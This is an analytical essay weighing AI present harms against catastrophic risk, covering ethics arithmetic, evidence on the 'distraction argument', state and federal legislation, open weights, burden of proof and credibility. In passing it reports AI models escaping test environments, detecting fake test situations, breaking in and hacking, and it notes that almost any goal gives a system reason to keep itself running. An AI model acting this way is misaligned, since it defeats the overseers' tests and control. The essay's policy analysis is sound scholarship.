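People also tend to feel more strongly about a victim they can identify than about a statistic. A town may spend millions on rescuing a trapped miner after refusing to spend a smaller sum on making the mine safe. This tendency favours helping people like the parents in the Dutch benefits scandal, whose names are known. It adds little support for the audits, because the regulator can't name the patients the software will wrongly turn away next year. Those patients are statistical victims, like the people the tests would save.

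A related approach is to compare the risks that individuals face. Suppose a million patients depend on the software and each has a 1% chance of dying because of it. The audits would remove that risk, whereas the tests would reduce each person's risk of death by one in a million. Each patient therefore has a claim to the audits that is 10,000 times stronger than anyone's claim to the tests. Some philosophers deny that many weak claims can outweigh a strong one, and Thorstad lists work by Emma Curran and Karri Heikkinen among the challenges of this kind to longtermism. On this view, the claims to the tests could match the patients' claims to the audits only if the tests reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one percentage point.

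Taken strictly, the view implies that we should protect one person from a 2% risk of death before protecting 8 billion people from a 1% risk. A milder version avoids this by considering how many people are affected when their individual claims are similar in strength, and it would still favour the audits here. But opponents can object to measuring the strength of claims by risk at all. If the catastrophe happened, each victim would lose as much as any patient, and it seems arbitrary to call their claims weak because nobody knew in advance whether it would happen.

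Owen gives a different reason, that a government owes more to people it is already wronging. Thorstad, citing Chiara Cordelli, mentions a similar position, that duties to repair injustice take precedence over promoting the welfare of people in the far future. Greaves and MacAskill's argument leaves room for this, since they hold that people should choose an action with much better effects if the personal sacrifice is comparatively small and the action breaks no serious moral constraint. A government that knowingly lets its software refuse treatment while it pays for tests may be breaking such a constraint.

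If stopping the wrong is an absolute duty, the probability of catastrophe doesn't matter. But the duty may not require the audits, because the government could switch the software off instead. That might cost less than auditing it and leave money for the tests.

### Very small chances

If the tests reduce the chance of human extinction by one in a million, they will almost certainly save nobody, because they either prevent extinction or achieve nothing. Ordinary safety rules also reduce each person's risk by tiny amounts, but across a whole country they prevent a fairly predictable number of deaths.

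In philosophy, *fanaticism* means letting a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweigh a large and nearly certain one. Thornley gives the example of spending $1 billion on aligning superintelligence for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now. Greaves and MacAskill consider the charge of fanaticism one of the most pressing objections to their view and give two replies.

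Rejecting fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast loss can outweigh a certain harm, also has implausible consequences. For example, a regulator who ignored every risk reduction smaller than one in 10,000 would turn down a hundred programmes that each reduced the risk by one in 20,000, even though together they would reduce it by about half a percentage point.

Their other reply is that the probabilities may not be so small. This reply suits the AI dispute better, because many people in the catastrophic-risk camp think the danger itself is large. Someone who expects the tests to reduce the risk by 200 in a million, or one in 5,000, could accept the one-in-10,000 rule and still choose the tests.

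Risk aversion can also favour the tests. People pay more for house insurance than they expect to get back because they want to avoid ruin. A government that viewed extinction the same way would give the tests extra weight.

### What a count of deaths leaves out

Moving the audits to hospitals made the arithmetic easier but left out much of what people concerned about present harms care about. The audits in the original example save livelihoods rather than lives, so they would have no value if only deaths counted.

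Counting harms also leaves out how they are distributed. If the hospital software turns away mostly members of one minority, those patients have a complaint that the victims of a random fault would not have. And a welfare office that uses secret software has power over people who cannot challenge it, even in a year when it makes no mistakes. Political philosophers call this unaccountable power *domination*. People who object to it think that some treatment is wrong regardless of the total harm.

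Shulman and Thornley's approach can include some of this, because they want governments to count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They cite a US Department of Justice analysis of access to public buildings, which considered how much people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to people who do. But this makes a minority's protection depend on how much everyone else cares about that minority, and people may be willing to pay least for the groups that suffer most from discrimination.

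A stronger response is that catastrophic risk is unjust in the same ways. A few companies may be imposing it on billions of people who have no say, many of them in countries that will gain little from AI. Permanent rule by an AI system, or by whoever controls it, would be an extreme form of domination. Justice is therefore a reason for the regulator to value both programmes more than it would if it only counted deaths. It favours the audits most clearly when the injustice is certain and the catastrophe very unlikely. Anyone who would put the audits first at any probability of catastrophe has to do so even if extinction is more likely than not.

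### How far each value changes the choice

The table applies each value to the hospital version of the example. The break-even column shows how much the tests would have to reduce the chance of catastrophe to match the audits. The last two columns show what someone with each value would choose if they expected the tests to reduce that chance by one in a million, or by the 200 in a million that follows from the worried forecasters' estimate.

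| Value | Camp it tends to favour | Break-even, per million | Choice at 1 | Choice at 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count all living people equally | Neither | 1.25 | Audits | Tests |
| Also count 100 trillion future people | Catastrophic-risk | 0.0001 | Tests | Tests |
| Also count 40 billion future people | Catastrophic-risk | 0.2 | Tests | Tests |
| Discount a catastrophe ten years away by 7% a year | Present-harms | 2.5 | Audits | Tests |
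| Count the patients twice because they are worse off | Present-harms | 2.5 | Audits | Tests |
| Favour victims who can be identified | Present-harms | 1.25 | Audits | Tests |
| Ignore reductions below one in 10,000 | Present-harms | 100 | Audits | Tests |
| Refuse to add weak claims together | Present-harms | 10,000 | Audits | Audits |
| Stop wronging people before doing anything else | Present-harms | None | Audits | Audits |

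Discounting and giving extra weight to the worse off change the conclusion only for people who put the chance of catastrophe between 1.25 and 2.5 in a million. The estimates of worried and sceptical forecasters differ by a factor of more than 160, so a value that only doubles one side of the comparison will seldom change the conclusion. A rule against acting on tiny chances has more effect, but it stops applying once the estimate is high enough.

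Counting future people changes the choice only for those who think the tests would achieve very little. For the worried forecasters, the possible deaths of people alive today are enough to justify the tests. That may be why longtermism matters less to the AI dispute than its critics suppose. Swoboda and colleagues observe that many advocates of reducing existential risk consider both present and future risks.

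Unlike the other values in the table, the two at the bottom can lead someone who expects a catastrophe to choose the audits anyway. No forecast that either group has made would change that person's mind. Marcetic and Mollick, who are not sceptics, may hold values like these, or they may share Karin's values and believe that catastrophe already gets too much attention.

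## Priorities: whether attention to one danger is taken from the other

Ethan Mollick, who takes the danger of catastrophe seriously, told Mills that if panic about AI settles on "it's going to kill us all", nobody will be able to talk about anything else. This is the *distraction argument*, the claim that talk of future AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Evidence about how time and money shift when one danger becomes prominent could test this claim, but people on both sides have mostly asserted their answer.

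### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from newspaper articles, blogs and interviews:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
   - AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
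   - Political leaders aim their proposed laws at future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. Therefore, it distracts from dealing with that harm.

For each effect cited in the distraction argument, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but tobacco and energy executives were prominent in debates about their own industries, and they usually played risks down. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life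 Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

None of the four effects in their version is the one many critics complain about most, a loss of attention or money for people who work on present harms. The argument also has an unstated premise, that present harms deserve the attention more. A fire alarm takes everyone's attention away from a meeting, but nobody calls it a distraction if the building is on fire. Proof that attention had moved would therefore trouble only people who think catastrophic risk gets more attention than it deserves.

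The distraction argument combines three claims that need different evidence:

- **Attention:** the public and the press take less notice of present harms.
- **Money and talent:** funders and researchers work on catastrophe instead of present harms.
- **Avoidance:** lawmakers or companies talk about the future to escape duties they have now.

### Public attention

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the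 New York Times so that they would differ only in subject matter.

Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact of each would be. If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than the control group does.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
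|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
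| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large, and researchers usually require one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because testing many hypotheses makes a false positive more likely.

Only one of these results suggests distraction. In Study 2, people who had read extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not reproduce it. The figures for Study 3 imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with a drop as large as the one in Study 2. But the studies also differed in sample and method. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, and all participants in that study rated one randomly chosen outcome of each kind, while those in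 Study 3 rated every outcome.

In Study 1, the extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of immediate harm. Participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs.

The article's ratings are weaker evidence about attention, because people can rate both dangers nine out of ten but can't read two articles at once or give the same evening to two campaigns. The first two studies also included ranking questions, which force a choice, but the article's test of distraction uses the ratings. Reading five headlines once is also very different from living through three years of news coverage.

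A student project with 82 respondents varied the order of its questions. Respondents who were asked about AI safety first were no less concerned about AI bias, and they were somewhat more supportive of policies against it. A survey this small could only have detected a large effect.

News coverage does not seem to have abandoned present harms either. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that the news emphasizes tangible harms to society, such as misinformation, more than academic papers do. However, its malicious use category, which ranks second in the news, covers weapons as well as fraud and surveillance. The comparison also cannot show what editors would have published if nobody had warned of extinction.

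To track changes over time, Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023, a few months after the open letters. Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and most of the prominent critics and organisations had held steady or risen. Grunewald also estimated how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. Most effects were indistinguishable from zero, with exceptions in both directions. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3, and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, rose by 0.3. His model assumes that only general interest in AI affected both kinds of search, which is doubtful. The data also end long before the warnings of September 2026.

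*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against catastrophic risk distracting individuals from present harms, but leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A member of the public can worry about both dangers, but a legislator has a limited number of committee days, an editor has one front page, and a foundation has an annual budget. All three could neglect present harms even if the public's concern never changed.

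### Money and talent

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) asserts that policy attention and funding are going to rules for a superintelligence, and that nobody can design such rules until one exists. To show that this money came from work on present harms, someone would have to estimate how much that work would otherwise have received. Knowing only how much it did receive, in total or as a share of funding, is not enough.

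Suppose that foundations give $10 million a year to work on present harms, and that warnings of extinction then attract a new donor who gives $30 million to work on catastrophic risk. The share going to present harms falls from 100% to 25%, but the amount is still $10 million. Now suppose instead that funding for present harms rises from $10 million to $12 million, but would have reached $15 million if the warnings had not led one foundation to change its priorities. The warnings have then cost that work $3 million, even though its funding grew.

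Grunewald's figures are totals, but some individual grants are also known. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. So funding for this work continued when extinction became a popular subject. But foundations may have decided on some of these grants before the open letters, and the figures don't show what they would have given if extinction had drawn less attention. Grants made in 2025 and 2026 would be a better test, because foundations have since had time to change their priorities.

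The evidence on talent is mostly indirect. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests five factors that explain which AI risks companies and academics work on, including existing regulation, commercial incentives and how easily people can identify a harm. It suggests that companies prioritize discrimination and hate speech partly because the law already covers them. If that is right, a new law on wrongful benefit decisions would attract more researchers to that problem than ending discussion of extinction risk would. *Brainrot* leaves testing these factors to future work. The two research fields seldom engage with each other, so established researchers probably don't often switch between them. Any diversion of talent is more likely to appear in what new doctoral students choose to study.

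### What lawmakers have done

Avoidance is hard to prove because it concerns motives. But if it is happening, we would expect lawmakers to write a great deal about future dangers and little about present ones.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that concern about catastrophic risk has not distracted politicians from present harms. They cite President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses. They also cite California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. The California example is weaker now, because a year later the state enacted SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

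Two larger counts use the same list of risks, which researchers at MIT compiled. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026. *Regulating AI* (2026) covers reports by AI committees in 18 states.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Federal documents with detailed measures | State reports that mention it |
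|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 | 44% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 | 11% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 | 16% |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 37 | 61% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 7 | 44% |
| Concentration of power | 21 | 1 | 16% |

Federal documents mention rogue AI about as rarely as they mention damage to jobs, and the state committees ignored it. Federal officials write more about weapons than about discrimination, while state committees do the opposite. This difference may only reflect the federal government's responsibility for national security.

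The federal count includes bills that never passed and leaves out general laws, such as civil rights statutes, that also apply to hiring software. A language model classified the documents. Legislators can mention a risk without doing anything about it, so the column for detailed measures is probably the better guide to their effort. In that column, discrimination (37 documents) is fairly close to weapons and mass harm (48).

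State bills show a similar emphasis on present harms. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025), automated or high-risk decisions account for 11.7% of the year's bills and employment for 9.6%. Bills on the most advanced models account for 2.9%, and another 5.4% come under the heading "AI Safety".

Brennen (2026) reports in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* that states had enacted 109 AI laws by 1 July, but that broad protection against algorithmic discrimination had almost completely collapsed. Colorado severely cut back its law, the best known of this kind. If other concerns displaced discrimination, they were mostly other present harms. States passed 14 laws on companion chatbots and at least six on health insurers' use of AI, while only Illinois was close to enacting a full safety law for advanced models. Critics could still see the loss of discrimination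 protections as the distraction they had predicted, since alarm about advanced AI was growing at the time. Brennen thinks federal pressure on the states helped to shape what they passed.

The best evidence for avoidance comes from Congress, where Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose more about those models and report critical safety incidents. It would also protect whistleblowers and restrict state AI laws for three years.

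Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that more than 200 state lawmakers signed a letter against this override, warning that it could extend to laws that protect workers and homebuyers from discrimination. Demand Progress' *AI Preemption* (2026) predicts that companies will claim that nearly every state law regulates AI "development", and that states will give up because they can't afford years of litigation. If so, a law presented as protection against catastrophe would free companies from duties they have now. The override would also weaken state government, the level whose AI committees discuss discrimination most often.

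But many people who worry about catastrophe oppose this bargain too. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The group's head, Brendan Steinhauser, welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed the override of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal plan yet for the safety of advanced AI, but says the override would make it do more harm than good.

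The override of state AI laws has also appeared alongside protections against present harms. Stan (2026) reported in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* that the administration would support laws on children's safety, digital impersonation and age checks in exchange for blocking state AI laws. In September, Senate negotiators combined an override with a duty on developers to prevent catastrophic risks. Supporters of the override seem willing to attach it to whichever safety law might pass. Congress could enact any of these protections without the override, so concern about catastrophe does not itself require weaker civil rights laws.

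### The reverse complaint

People who worry about catastrophe complain in turn that concern about present harms delays preparation for something much worse. They have some reason to feel pushed aside, since the headline of Nature's 2023 editorial was a call to stop talking about AI doomsday. *Big bang, low bar* replies to critics who want to postpone the subject in favour of immediate risks, a delay that would matter a great deal if the danger is close.

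The complaint that present harms draw attention away from catastrophic risk needs the same evidence as the reverse complaint. The state committees didn't mention rogue AI, but that doesn't show that discrimination crowded it out, just as the small number of federal documents about jobs doesn't show that weapons crowded those out. Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, but the distraction results they report are for the extinction headlines. The student survey did test both directions, and people who thought about bias first were no less concerned about safety.

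Two decisions by politicians are more direct evidence. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he objected that its focus on the largest models overlooked dangers from smaller, specialised ones. He also said the bill might burden California's AI companies, so concern about other harms was not his only reason.

The other decision was Senator Ted Cruz's. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that he cancelled a session, scheduled before the August recess, for his committee to amend and vote on legislation, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. In September he said the committee might still hold such a session, so the delay may be short. If his stated reason was the real one, a present harm did take time from the danger of biological and nuclear catastrophe, which he was also working on. This is a better example of crowding out than anything the survey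 experiments found, though it is a single case and runs in the opposite direction from the distraction argument.

### Policies that serve both aims

Many proposals would at least partly help with both kinds of danger. Illinois legislators passed a bill requiring yearly independent audits of the most advanced models. New York's Senate passed one requiring independent audits of high-risk systems to prevent discrimination, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*. Both states need rules that give auditors access to a company's systems and stop the company from choosing a friendly auditor. But an auditor who can find bias in benefits software may know nothing about virology. A single audit law covering both dangers would save legislators time, though it would not pay for both kinds of expert.

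Incident reporting is useful to both camps, because the same office could record a wrongly stopped benefit and a model that escaped its test environment. Small failures may also be early signs of larger ones. The main risk is a narrow definition of "incident". If companies had to report only events that could kill dozens of people, the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal would not have qualified.

Liability makes companies pay for the harm they cause, which gives them a reason to prevent it. It works better for present harms than for catastrophic ones. A company can compensate a thousand rejected job applicants, but it would go bankrupt long before compensating the families of fifty million dead, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid a disaster on that scale. Lawmakers could partly make up for this by requiring insurance or safety checks before release.

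Swoboda and colleagues also give an example of a measure that mainly addresses one danger. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but do nothing about existential risk. This creates a conflict only if the same engineers would otherwise have worked on reducing existential risk.

### When one aim really costs the other

Two aims trade off only if they draw on the same limited resource or need rules that cannot both be in force. Karin's tests and Owen's audits compete for money, because their regulator can pay for only one programme. If parliament doubled the budget, the regulator could run both, and Karin and Owen could stop arguing without either changing their mind. The federal override is a conflict between rules, since a state cannot enforce a discrimination law that Congress has blocked, however much money it has.

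The hardest conflict over rules is whether companies should release powerful models openly. Open release means publishing a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can run and alter the model. Outside researchers can then look for bias without asking permission. Hospitals and small firms don't have to depend on a few large suppliers, who might otherwise decide how everyone else may use the technology.

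But once a company publishes a model, users can also remove its safeguards by training it further, and the company cannot recall the copies. If the model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, a single release might cause a disaster. With more money, the regulator would still have to choose between allowing publication and requiring the company to keep the model secret.

As a compromise, a company could let approved researchers examine a closed model, or publish weaker models and hold back the strongest. This would satisfy many people who want to study bias, but it would do less for those who object to concentrated power, because the company or the government would still decide whom to approve.

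Open release also divides each camp. People who campaign against fraud or deepfake pornography may want fewer models without safeguards in circulation. Someone whose greatest fear is permanent rule by whoever controls AI has a reason to spread the technology widely. Yann LeCun expects good systems from many developers to contain any that go rogue. Part of the disagreement is factual, since withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already public, but the first release at that level of capability matters a great deal.

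The government could soon have a larger part in this, because the Senate draft would let it block the release of models it judges unsafe, subject to appeal in federal court. If officials used that authority to allow closed models but forbid open ones, they would be accepting some concentration of power for the sake of safety. Hung and colleagues found only one federal document with detailed measures against such concentration.

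## Procedure: who decides, and who has to prove what

Some arguments about AI are about procedure, much as Roman defendants could challenge the trial itself. Some people say that companies should not be the ones to set limits on their own products, or that those who warn of catastrophe stand to gain from the warning. Others disagree about what counts as proof and who should have to provide it.

### The burden of proof

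Suppose a developer wants to release a model, and nobody can tell whether it would help someone start a pandemic. The developer can release it if the people warning about it have to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak, because whoever carries it loses if nobody can prove anything.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) puts the burden of proof on developers, both when they release a system and for as long as it operates. It appeals to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof that it will happen. *Affirmative safety* (2024) says that manufacturers in other dangerous industries already have to show that they keep risks below an acceptable level. Six British industries do this with *safety cases*, a method of presenting safety evidence.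 *Safety Cases* (2024) describes how AI developers could use the same method.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes an argument for this arrangement from Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice. He dissented when the court refused to reopen New Zealand's case over French nuclear tests, reasoning that whoever creates a danger may hold most of the information about it. That argument fits AI well, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest. But the paper also says that developers should fully understand the threat their products pose, and in practice they often don't. For example, Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of its models' break-ins even though it held the records of them.

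A weaker version of the principle allows governments to restrict a technology while the evidence is uncertain but does not require them to. It mainly protects them from the complaint that they acted too soon.

Critics object that precaution can justify anything. For example, no manufacturer can prove that a new vaccine will never contribute to a disaster. Precaution can also support opposite policies. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery, where delay is also deadly. Someone who accepts the comparison could demand that supporters of a pause prove the pause is safe.

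The best reply is to compare the two possible mistakes instead of demanding certainty. Let *L* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model, *C* the harm from holding back a safe one, and *p* the chance that the model is dangerous. Holding the model back does less harm on average if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C* / (*C* + *L*). If releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the developer has to show only that *p* is below 1%. A vaccine would usually pass this test, because doctors have long experience with similar vaccines and people would die if it were held back.

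This reply works less well for extinction. If *L* is a million times *C*, the limit falls to about one in a million, and no developer could show that the chance is that small. A defender of precaution then has to give a reason to think the danger is much more likely than that, or accept that tiny chances of vast losses can block almost any technology.

*Taking control* (2023) would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer had affirmative evidence of safety. It concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Until they learn how, the rule would amount to a moratorium, which some people who want developers to carry the burden of proof may not intend. The paper also criticises company policies that rely on testing for dangerous abilities, because they let development continue until someone finds a danger. *Intolerable Risk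 Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would instead have governments set the limits on risk and developers show that they have kept within them, so a company could not choose the 1% for itself.

Present harms raise the same question. A rejected applicant may have to show that hiring software treated her unfairly, although the employer and the vendor hold the data. Weeramantry's argument would shift this burden too. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), the engineer Heidy Khlaaf criticises people who say that future AI risks justify regulation but existing harms do not. They could defend treating the two differently on the basis of the scale of the harm, but not on the basis of who has the information.

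### What counts as evidence

Andreessen's complaint that claims about AI destroying humanity are untestable concerns the type of evidence as well as its strength. Research on AI safety and research on AI ethics use different types of evidence. *Whose Safety?* (2026) compared 2,182 safety papers with 4,226 ethics papers, all published between 2020 and 2025. It found automated metrics, such as benchmark scores, in 93.8% of the safety papers and 68.5% of the ethics papers. Safety researchers rarely audited systems in use or studied the people affected by them.

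The paper argues that safety research therefore lacks the evidence that has revealed most of the documented harm to Black communities. Of the 77 papers that name such communities, 21% draw on participants, 19% on deployed systems and 14% on audits. These add up to 54%, so even if no paper used more than one of these sources, only a bare majority used any of them.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
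|---|---|---|
| Documented injuries | A system in use has harmed people | How common the harm is, or whether something worse will happen |
| Testimony of those affected | What happened to them, including facts that officials missed | How the system works inside, or how many others it has harmed |
| Multi-step theoretical argument | What would follow if the premises were true | That the premises are true |
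| Tests on models | What a particular model did under particular conditions | What it will never do, or how an organisation will use it |

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reports that fairness researchers treat people with little power as early indicators of harmful technology, because those people are more exposed to it. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, innocent parents knew that the accusations against them were false while the tax authority was still demanding repayment. But they could not have learned from the demands that a computer program counted foreign nationality as a risk factor, so somebody had to examine the program to find that out.

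If a regulator accepted only documented injuries as evidence, it would have to ignore every unprecedented danger, including real ones, because none has injured anyone yet. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth. Engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of those successes. But a shuttle with a 10% chance of disaster on every flight would complete nine flights safely about 39% of the time (0.9 to the ninth power), so the record was weak evidence of safety.

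However, if a regulator accepted every plausible story, it would have no way to reject the false ones. Forecasters often distrust long chains of reasoning for this reason. A theoretical argument is more useful when it leads to a testable premise. For example, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to keep itself running predicts behaviour that researchers can look for in models.

Tests have limits, especially when a model can detect that the situation is fake, as Anthropic's newer models could. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a standard measure of a model's accuracy, adds that a company may ship a product that fails its tests. The paper argues that technical experts cannot replace people who study how organisations use technology, because the harms come from both the technology and its use. For example, an engineer can measure how often a model makes mistakes,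 but someone also has to find out whether welfare staff ever overrule it.

### Who is entitled to speak

In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in Science, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson question who gets to define the problem. Nelson had led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. According to Data & Society's summary, Lazar and Nelson argue that the technical agenda for AI safety cannot settle what companies should answer for or how society should govern AI, and that people with a wider range of values should take part. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, quotes them as saying that unchecked digital technologies serve profit and power at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy, and that making AI safe includes protecting those values.

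A committee has to decide both how much risk there is and how much is acceptable. A more representative committee would not know any more about whether a test environment is secure, but engineers have no special authority on how much risk to accept. It is harder to say what role everyone else should have. Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, says that community advocacy groups may have significant knowledge to offer but that their precise role in AI's development is still an open question.

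Eliezer Yudkowsky, by contrast, told Albergotti that he wanted separate names for preventing extinction and for making bank loans fair. He guessed that bias researchers were broadening the word "safety" to "kill anti-extinction efforts". Nelson answered that work on safe algorithms had always used a broad definition and that the British government had narrowed it. Hers is a historical claim that anyone can check. Even if Yudkowsky's guess about motives is correct, it would not show that the broad definition is bad.

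The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a more hostile argument in "The TESCREAL bundle" (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of them hope that technology will transform humanity, or give great weight to the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the ambition to build AGI through these movements to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They argue that the eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people trying to build AGI. They also argue that these people's systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

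One reply is that an idea's origins don't determine whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson developed much of modern statistics while promoting eugenics, but correlation coefficients still work. The label also groups people who want to build superintelligence quickly with people who want to ban it. Someone can also worry about an AI catastrophe without belonging to any of the seven movements. Shulman and Thornley's calculation, for instance, relies only on the value that US agencies put on American lives.

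Gebru and Torres could answer that history is a good reason to look harder at assumptions a community takes for granted, such as the idea that more intelligence is always better. That seems fair, but history isn't a reason to reject those assumptions.

They also argue, without relying on history, that engineers can test a system with a specific application but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI. They conclude that researchers should build tools for defined tasks instead. *Taking control* similarly concedes that experts cannot yet show that advanced AI is safe, so two of the catastrophic-risk camp's harshest critics agree with some of its most worried members on this point.

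### How much to discount an interested party

Listeners can judge an argument by its premises, whoever makes it, but accepting testimony requires trusting the speaker. If a company reports that its unreleased model can help design a weapon, outsiders usually cannot check, so it makes sense to ask whether the company would have said so even if it were false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. They believe the firm would warn of it with probability 0.9 if it were real, and 0.6 if it were not, because warnings also make the firm's product sound powerful. The chance that the danger is real and the firm warns is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The chance that the danger is not real and the firm still warns is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. After hearing the warning, the listener should put the chance that the danger is real at 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14%.

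| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it is not | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm that gains something from warnings | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |
| Firm that would warn anyway | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| Firm that loses sales by warning | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36% |

If a firm would issue a warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence either way, and a listener who thought the danger 10% likely should still think so. People who dismiss a danger because a company has an interest in announcing it mistakenly lower that estimate towards zero. The warning would count against the danger only if the firm were more likely to issue it when the danger was not real.

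With the same numbers, silence from the firm in the first row should lower the listener's estimate from 10% to about 3%, because that firm would rarely keep quiet about a real danger.

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, accepts that Coxon and Hubinger gave their warnings in good faith, but says that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. A sincere warning can be uninformative, because someone who joined a safety-minded company already fearing catastrophe might warn about it whatever they saw there. But Coxon gave up his job, so money probably doesn't explain his warning.

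Ball makes a stronger objection when he asks how Hubinger arrived at his estimate of more than 10%. If Hubinger explained his reasoning, listeners could examine it without trusting him. Ball also notes that when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the widely reported hacking by an OpenAI model, an example that required no inside knowledge. Coxon's employment history is therefore irrelevant to that argument.

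Several warnings together may also be weaker evidence than they seem. According to Data & Society, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community that connects AI safety with effective altruism and longtermism. Its members share online forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. Ten people who learned their views from one another provide much less evidence than ten who reached them separately. The same applies to critics who cite one another, and critics also have careers and reputations at stake.

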